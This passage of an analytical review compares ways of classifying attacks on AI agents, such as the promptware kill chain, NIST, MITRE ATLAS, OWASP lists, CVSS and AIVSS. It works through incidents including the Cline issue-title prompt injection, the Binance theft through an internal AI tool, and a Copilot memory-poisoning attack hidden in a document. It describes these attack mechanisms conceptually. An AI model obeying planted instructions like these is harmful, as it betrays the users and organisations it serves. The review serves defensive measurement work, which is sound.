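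Taking the highest value on each axis produces a short record that helps a security team judge urgency. (Access channels have no ranking, so the record has to list them all.) But the record describes an attack that never took place. The person who wrote the issue title had no access to Cline's published code then, and the title by itself affected only a temporary computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) similarly combines the access of the first step with the scope of the last in its headline. The 4,000 figure also counts downloads, so the number of machines may be smaller.

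A list of families can include every family in the Cline attack, but it doesn't record their order. The same list would fit an attack that ran in the opposite direction, with a malicious package that planted hidden instructions for an agent to read. A company could stop the Cline attack by restricting what its agent does with bug reports, but it would have to check its packages to stop the reverse attack.

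The ordered sequence preserves these differences, but it takes longer to write, and two analysts might divide the same chain differently. One workable rule is to start a new step whenever the entry on any axis changes, which keeps all five rows of the Cline table separate. The sequence is the best record to store because an analyst can produce the other three from it but can't rebuild it from them.

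### Comparison with the promptware kill chain

Security teams already describe attacks in stages, which they call a kill chain. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapt the idea to "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malware. Their chain has seven stages:

1. *Initial access*: a prompt injection puts the attacker's text in front of the model.
2. *Privilege escalation*: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
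3. *Reconnaissance*: the text makes the model find out which files and tools are within reach.
4. *Persistence*: the text survives in memory or in documents that the system will search again.
5. *Command and control*: the system regularly fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. *Actions on objective*: the attacker steals data, moves money or does whatever else he came for.

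An attack can skip or merge stages, although command and control requires persistence. Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and found that attacks had grown from two or three stages to as many as five. Many of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of how many reached four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 going by the filled cells in its table.

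A stage describes the purpose of a step, which the three axes leave out, so stages and axes can describe the same attack differently. Brodt and colleagues mark EchoLeak as persistent because its email waits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it, but there is no reason to record that stored state on the impact axis, since the harm was a leak.

In the Cline incident, the issue title is initial access. The agent apparently needed no jailbreak, because it would install a package without one. Running the attacker's program is an action on objective, and Brodt and colleagues note that this may start a separate kill chain that does not involve prompts. The cache, the tokens and the release would belong to that second chain. A database that covered only promptware would therefore record the incident only up to step 2, before any user received the unwanted software.

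Stages are still helpful for choosing defences. For example, a company that prevents hostile text from persisting also prevents command and control. An analyst can record both kinds of information by adding a stage name to each row of a sequence.

### The chance that a whole chain succeeds

If *p*ᵢ is the chance that step *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability

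*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole attack, so a defender can work on whichever step is easiest to block. Blocking an early step is better if later steps do damage before the attack is complete, as when the tokens leak.

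Attackers can repeat some steps. Bargury found that the account behind the Cline issue opened and closed more test issues over the next few days. Suppose an injection works 30% of the time and each of the other four steps works 80% of the time. With one try at the injection, the chain succeeds 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 12% of the time. Ten independent tries raise the chance that the injection works at least once to 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%, and the chain's chance of success to 40%. Further tries hardly help, because the other four steps limit the total to 41%. A company that can't prevent repeated injection attempts may gain more by strengthening its defenses at a step that the attacker can try only once.

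Multiplying success rates from separate benchmarks can make a chain look much less likely to succeed than it is. For example, half of all attackers might be experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the rest novices who succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is then 50%, which suggests that 0.5⁵, or 3%, of five-step chains succeed. But the experts complete 0.9⁵, or 59%, of theirs and the novices almost none, so the true figure is about 30%. The formula needs the chance of each step given success at the earlier ones, because nearly everyone who reaches the second step is an expert.

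Probabilities also multiply for defenders who have several things to fix. Cline had three tokens to cancel, and one mistake was enough to allow the release. If each cancellation independently works 95% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one token remains valid.

### How the method changes the count

Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year: 60 are prompt injections and nothing more, 20 are malicious packages and nothing more, and 20 are five-step chains like Cline's. The number of injections depends on how the analyst records the chains:

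| Method | Entries for prompt injection | All entries | Injection's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary class, chosen by how the attacker got in | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Primary class, chosen by what reached the users | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| List of families, three for each chain | 80 | 140 | 57% |
| Sequence, with every step counted | 80 | 180 | 44% |

The highest-value method gives no count by family. With the other methods, injection makes up from 44% to 80% of the same year's attacks. Counting every step would also make attacks appear to increase whenever chains got longer, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

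Published totals have a similar problem, because the ranking of attack types can depend on whether attacks or sources are counted. Truong-Le and colleagues counted more tool attacks than prompt injections, but prompt injections appear in 38 of their sources and tool attacks in 21.

Databases can also count one event more than once. OSV, a public database of software flaws, has two entries for the Cline release: *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a security advisory that rates the severity as low, and *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), which lists the release as a malicious package. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* covers the whole chain in one entry. Combining the two databases without matching their entries would therefore give three incidents. A search for "prompt injection" would miss the advisory, which never mentions it.

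It seems best to count each incident once and report separately how many incidents involved each family. A report should warn readers that the family figures will add up to more than the total.

### One AI step in a $6.3 billion theft

In the Cline incident, a record can easily hide the AI step behind the conventional ones. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 has the opposite problem, because the AI step can seem to account for everything that followed. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial findings:

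- In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned about his job and his colleagues.
- In September, attackers posing as recruiters got another employee to download a malicious coding assignment.
- On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems.
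- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to deploy a program that started the theft.

They took more than $6.3 billion, of which Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI has blamed North Korea, whose leader's sister rejected the accusation.

Some commentators give AI a central role in the theft. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who had AI write software for them. That explanation fits at most the June download, since the employee in September fell for a fake job interview. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes the narrower claim that the hijacked tool is the new element, because security experts talk more about hackers' use of AI than about the risk from a company's own AI tools (UA.News, *Expert says Binance internal AI was used in hack*).

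Segal's account also supports the other side. He points out that the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions did not depend on a language model. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes a Binance statement that lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of five techniques.

Analysts in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) went further and saw no sign of AI at all. They were speaking the day after the theft, before Binance had disclosed the hijacked tool, and were mostly discussing whether the attackers had used AI themselves. Constantin (2026) mostly discusses the same question in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reporting that experts believe North Korean hackers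 use AI to research and deceive their targets. That would be an attack carried out with AI, which is different from hijacking Binance's tool.

The AI step seems to have been important, since it took the attackers from one computer to another that had the permission they needed. But they had been targeting Binance for months and might have found another way. The Block and ITPro don't explain how the attackers turned the tool against the other engineers. They may have used a prompt injection, or just given the tool commands it would have accepted from the employee whose computer they controlled. Until Binance explains, the record should leave the family and the access channel open.

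The size of the loss doesn't show how much the AI step mattered. If an analyst divides the theft into five necessary steps and attributes the whole $6.3 billion loss to each, the total is $31.5 billion. Dividing the loss equally attributes $1.26 billion to the AI tool, but nothing suggests that the steps were equally important. The direct effect of the AI step was control of two computers, so its entry should record that, and the $6.3 billion should be recorded for the incident as a whole. Otherwise, one theft could distort a database. If 99 other attacks on AI systems had cost $1 million each, adding the Binance theft as the hundredth would raise the average loss to about $64 million.

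## Do different people and different schemes sort the same attack the same way?

Two analysts could follow the same rules to write up the Binance theft step by step and still fill in different entries. Researchers test for this by having two people sort the same attacks separately and comparing the results. The comparison must allow for chance, because two people who were guessing would sometimes agree.

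### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, allows for lucky agreement. If two coders agree on a share *p*ₒ of the items and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find *p*ₑ, multiply the two coders' shares for each class and add up the results. For example, if one coder calls 30% of attacks backdoors and the other 20%, they would both say "backdoor" about 6% of the time by luck.

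Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders sort attacks on agents into their eight classes. The coders chose the same class for 125 of 159 attacks, or 78.62%, and κ was 0.75. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.7862 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.14.

People guessing among eight equally common classes would agree 12.5% of the time, so 14% is plausible. The coders' agreement was three quarters of the way from guessing to perfect, which is good for classes that overlap this much.

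Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every paper gets the same answer. The same coders agreed 98.98% of the time on whether a paper had an empirical component, yet κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was about zero. If one coder said "yes" for all 98 papers and the other for 97, their actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance would both be 98.98%.

The coders agreed only 40.91% of the time on which component a defence protects, but the question had many possible answers, so chance would have produced only about 6% agreement. The κ was therefore 0.37, higher than the 0.28 for whether a paper contained evidence of an attack, on which the coders agreed 88.78% of the time.

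### Deciding what counts as one attack

The 159 attacks were only those that both coders recorded and classified. One coder found 280 attacks in the sources and the other found 251, for a total of 367 different attacks. Only 164 of these, or 45%, were on both lists. If coders agree on an attack only when both recorded it and gave it the same class, agreement falls to 125 out of 367, or 34%.

Some of the mismatches may come from how the coders divided the same material. One coder might record hidden instructions in emails and in web pages as a single attack, while the other records two. The rules favour a single record if both work by the same mechanism, but a coder has to judge whether they do. A resolver reviewed the disagreements and produced the final list of 284. The coders' lists of defences differed even more: one had 412 entries, the other had 218, and they shared 172.

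These results provide little evidence of how consistently people apply the three axes. The study's codebook has entries for attacker access, downstream impact, and persistence or propagation, but its agreement table doesn't cover any of them. The codebook has no entry for how much control the victim keeps.

No published study appears to have tested whether people place attacks consistently on the three axes. Zhang and colleagues presented the axes only as a "local organizing device" for one part of their review. The closest evidence comes from *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, which sorts attacks on a grid by the attacker's target (four rows) and the kind of defence the attack gets around (six columns). Two people who coded a sample of 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. When a second AI model re-sorted 200 attacks that the first had classified, the two models agreed on the row for 94.5%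 of them and on the exact cell for 80.5%.

Agreement on a whole placement can't be higher than agreement on the axis where analysts agree least, and is usually lower. If two analysts agreed 90% of the time on each of three axes, and agreement on each axis was independent of the others, they would agree on all three 73% of the time (0.9³). A fair test should also distinguish small disagreements from large ones. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "review" and "interrupt" the same as one between "review" and "cannot undo", but weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Weighted kappa would suit retained control and impact scope, which have ordered levels, better than access, which doesn't.

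Analysts may also disagree because they have different systems in mind. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injections by nine binary properties. It classifies the injected text together with the user's task and the system that reads the text. The same line in a document can be an injection if the user asked for a summary, and a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to follow the document, as with Maria's list.

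Only three of the nine properties depend mainly on the injected text, and judging the other six requires knowledge of the task, the system or both. The three axes depend on context at least as much, since an analyst can't tell from a hidden line in an email whether a clerk will review the payment or which systems the agent can reach. Two analysts should therefore agree on a description of the system before they compare placements.

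### What NIST, ATLAS, OWASP and the Japanese guide record

The best-known schemes leave out much of what the three axes record. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI modelled on an older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, sorts them by tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it).

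The NIST guide lists indirect prompt injection under three goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its behaviour and breaching privacy. Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise such overlaps as repetitive and confusing for practitioners. They have a stronger case with model poisoning, which has three different identifiers in the NIST index. Indirect prompt injection has the same identifier under all three goals, so a count of identifiers includes it only once.

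The Japanese guide avoids most of this by listing attacks and impacts separately. It links prompt injection to six of its eleven impacts. Some arrows in its diagrams run from an impact to a further attack it makes possible, which captures part of what happens in a chain.

OWASP publishes ranked lists of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in the August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year in a row. OWASP (2025) released a separate list of ten categories for agents, including "Agent Goal Hijack", "Tool Misuse", "Memory Poisoning" and "Cascading Failures", as abbreviated in Polygraf AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

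According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in a June 2026 report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Help Net Security doesn't name the six, but they could include changing an agent's goal, making it misuse a tool and planting a false memory, since a hidden instruction could do any of these. Some categories describe how an attacker gets in and others describe the result, so one technique can belong to most of them. That overlap is acceptable in a list of risks, but anyone who used the list to count attacks would count many of them more than once.

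| Scheme | What it sorts by | Retained control | Spread of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide | System type, life-cycle stage, goals, capabilities, knowledge | No entry | An entry for compromised connected resources, but no levels |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactics and techniques | No entry | A technique for prompts that copy themselves, but no levels |
| OWASP's agent list | Ten risks | No entry of its own | "Cascading Failures", but no levels |
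| Japanese guide | Eleven attacks and eleven impacts | No entry | Arrows from impacts to later attacks |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Mechanism, with separate entries for access, impact and other details | No entry | Persistence or propagation |
| Chang and colleagues | Nine properties of an injection | Whether a reviewer could see and understand the text | Whether the attack changes the agent's stored state |

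Dehghantanha is the source for the ATLAS entry on self-copying prompts. None of the six schemes records whether the victim can undo the harm. Most are meant for people who build or test systems, who need to know how an attack works more than whether a particular company can recall a payment.

### The comparison with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It comes from FIRST, an association of security response teams. Three of its measures somewhat resemble the three axes.

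*Attack vector* resembles attacker access, but its values (network, adjacent, local and physical; Rapid7, 2023) describe how close the attacker has to be, not what he can write to. Emailing the company's assistant, editing a web page and publishing a malicious tool would all normally be classed as "network", although the company needs a different defence against each.

Version 4.0 of CVSS, from 2023, divides *user interaction*, the help that an attack needs from a user, into passive and active. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction and turning off a security feature as an example of active interaction. If an employee sets off EchoLeak by asking Copilot an ordinary question, that would probably count as passive interaction. User interaction is different from retained control, which is what the victim can do to stop or reverse the attack.

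In version 3, *Scope* recorded whether a flaw in one component could harm others. It had only two values, unchanged and changed. Tenable says users found it confusing and hard to measure, and Rapid7 calls it "often criticized and misused".

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The CVSS version 3.1 formula gives 7.5 to a flaw that an outsider can easily exploit over a network, with no help from a user, to cause a high loss of confidentiality. Changing only the scope raises the score to 8.6, and also adding a low loss of integrity raises it to 9.3. Two organisations could therefore agree on how the attack worked and still arrive at these scores if they disagreed about where its effects stopped and whether it altered anything.

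Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* replaced scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent" systems. Each gets a rating of none, low or high for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This separates where the harm occurs from how bad it is, which a single scope value cannot do. The assessment of subsequent systems can also include human safety.

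Whoever rates an attack still has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a post on the forum of the software project XWiki, a developer describes trouble with the new ratings. The official guide suggests that an attack that runs a script in a visitor's browser harms the browser itself, but the developer couldn't see how. AI assistants raise the same difficulty. If Copilot leaks an email, one analyst might treat the mailbox as part of the vulnerable system, while another might treat it as a subsequent system.

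Version 4.0 also has optional entries that come closer to the other two axes. *Recovery* records whether a system recovers by itself, needs a person's help or cannot recover. *Automatable* records whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets. According to Stella Ops' *CVSS v4.0 Momentum in Vulnerability Management* (2025), entries of this kind don't change the score. A flaw with irreversible effects may therefore have the same score as one that a restart would fix.

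### Scores for AI systems

OWASP is developing an extension called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a web summary, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. An analyst starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and then rates ten features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous, including how autonomous it is and how many tools it can use. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* adds memory and interactions with other agents.

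AIVSS records system autonomy, which CVSS leaves out, and some of the conditions that let harm spread. A high autonomy rating doesn't show how much control the victim keeps, although AIVSS's separate mitigation factor might capture some of this.

The result is still a single number with a maximum of 10. Spektion, a security company, explains that the CVSS score is the minimum. A flaw that starts at 9.3 can therefore rise by only 0.7, however dangerous the agent is, while one that starts at 5 can rise by up to 5.

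OWASP's specification also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, whose levels are ordered but may be unevenly spaced. Giving an agent a second tool may add little danger, while letting it make payments may add a lot, even if each raises its rating by one step. The same problem would arise if someone numbered the levels of retained control from 1 to 4 and averaged them.

AIVSS also requires more judgements than CVSS, and Lakera, which sells AI security products, already complains that CVSS scores depend on who does the scoring. If two analysts had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of the ten features, independently of the other features, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Small differences might cancel out in the total, but the recorded feature scores would still differ.

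### One document under twelve schemes

One of the six real cases in Chang and colleagues' study is an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein:

1. A user asks Copilot to summarise the document, which contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Copilot writes the summary and, as instructed, asks whether it was helpful.
3. The user says yes or no. Either answer makes Copilot save a malicious instruction in its memory.
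4. The instruction affects later conversations, including answers that contain the user's secrets.

The table shows where this attack would probably go in each scheme. Chang and colleagues assigned their nine labels themselves, and the other entries are based on each scheme's published definitions.

| Scheme | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Three axes, as defined here | Content access to prepare, message access when the harm occurs; only undo for the stored instruction, cannot undo for leaked secrets; stored state |
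| Five-level table of Zhang and colleagues | Level 3, indirect prompt injection |
| NIST guide | Indirect prompt injection, under both integrity and privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection, with further techniques for the later steps |
| OWASP's agent list | Agent Goal Hijack, or Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Japanese guide | Prompt injection; internal data corrupted and possibly leaked |
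| Truong-Le and colleagues | Memory and retrieval poisoning |
| Dehghantanha | Persistence, which enables data theft |
| Mia and colleagues | Black-box jailbreak |
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | System and tool hijacking, by indirect injection |
| Chang and colleagues | Untrusted source, one payload, visible, readable, conditional, changes the agent, off-topic, alters content only, leaves the user's task intact |
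| CVSS 4.0 | Network vector, passive user interaction, loss of confidentiality and integrity |

Most of the schemes describe the attacker's text as arriving through a document and the model as following it, but they name the attack after different parts of it. Truong-Le and colleagues name it after memory because the attack couldn't work without the stored instruction. The NIST and Japanese guides name it after the injection that stored that instruction. Mia and colleagues use "jailbreak" for attacks through memory, tools and other agents as well as through the prompt, so an analyst who searched their survey for prompt injections could miss attacks that other surveys call prompt injections.

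Kim and colleagues would have trouble choosing between indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, since they use "memory poisoning" only when the attacker can manipulate the memory directly.

### Five meanings of "poisoning"

"Poisoning" is an especially unreliable name, because researchers use it for attacks through five of the six access channels:

| Term | What the attacker alters | Access channel | A likely first step in cleaning up |
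|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Training data | Remove the examples and retrain |
| Model poisoning | Weights or training code | Model | Replace the model |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description | Tool | Remove the tool |
| Memory poisoning | An agent's stored notes | Message, if the attacker can write to the memory directly | Delete the notes and any copies |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents that the system searches | Content | Delete the documents |

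Lists often combine several of these. OWASP's presentation at NIST shows that its 2025 list for language-model applications has a category called "Data and Model Poisoning". In OWASP's agent list, "Memory and Context Poisoning" covers stored notes, searchable collections and the context window, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. Kiribuchi and colleagues even use the word for a capability that some prompt injections require, the ability to "poison" information that the AI system consults.

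When a manager hears that the company's assistant "has been poisoned," they also need to know the channel to tell whether someone has to delete a file or spend weeks training a new model.

The opposite problem, one attack with many names, is also common. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found 29 names for GCG, the automated search for jailbreak strings, in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, had 11 names in 259 papers, so counting names would give a total of 40 attacks instead of two.

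### Which attacks the benchmarks test

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* used its grid of 24 cells to check which attacks public benchmarks cover. It concentrated on HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, and on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test indirect injections against agents. Together, these three cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 excluding the two that HarmBench covers only partly. Three more jailbreak benchmarks covered no additional cells.

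The same benchmarks cover about 80% of the field if coverage is measured by attack type. The six cells contain 409 of the 507 types in the study's tree, because researchers have described far more kinds of jailbreak than of any other attack. But this measure counts every type in a cell as covered, even if a benchmark tests only a few of them. HarmBench has 18 attack methods but is counted as covering four cells with 364 types, so the true share of types tested is probably much lower than 80%.

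The study's tree lists no attack types in one of the six cells, indirect injections that steal information, although the study says both InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover it. EchoLeak seems to belong there. The gap suggests that the tree is incomplete or that its sorting rules put such attacks in other cells.

None of the six benchmarks covers attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks of this kind can be very effective. One attack makes a model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly, so a customer would notice only the delay and the higher bill. Another cuts a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute.

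On the access axis, HarmBench mainly tests input access, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test content access. None of these benchmarks covers poisoned training data, which the audit excluded from its scope, or tools that are malicious from the start. More specialised benchmarks such as MCPTox and MemoryDojo fill some of these gaps, but a company learns little about its plugins from a good AgentDojo score.

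Coverage is also uneven within a single family of attack. Chang and colleagues applied their nine properties to nine prompt injection benchmarks. Most test cases used one visible, readable instruction that took effect unconditionally and did not change the agent's memory. The instruction in the Einstein document was also visible and readable, but it took effect only after the user replied, and it changed Copilot's memory. The largest benchmark, LLMail-Inject, has 208,095 different attack texts but only four scenarios.

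Nine properties with two values each give 144 ways to pair a value of one property with a value of another. About 19 of these pairs (13%) had no test case in any of the nine benchmarks. Chang and colleagues then altered 40 AgentDojo cases to have chosen properties, and some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.
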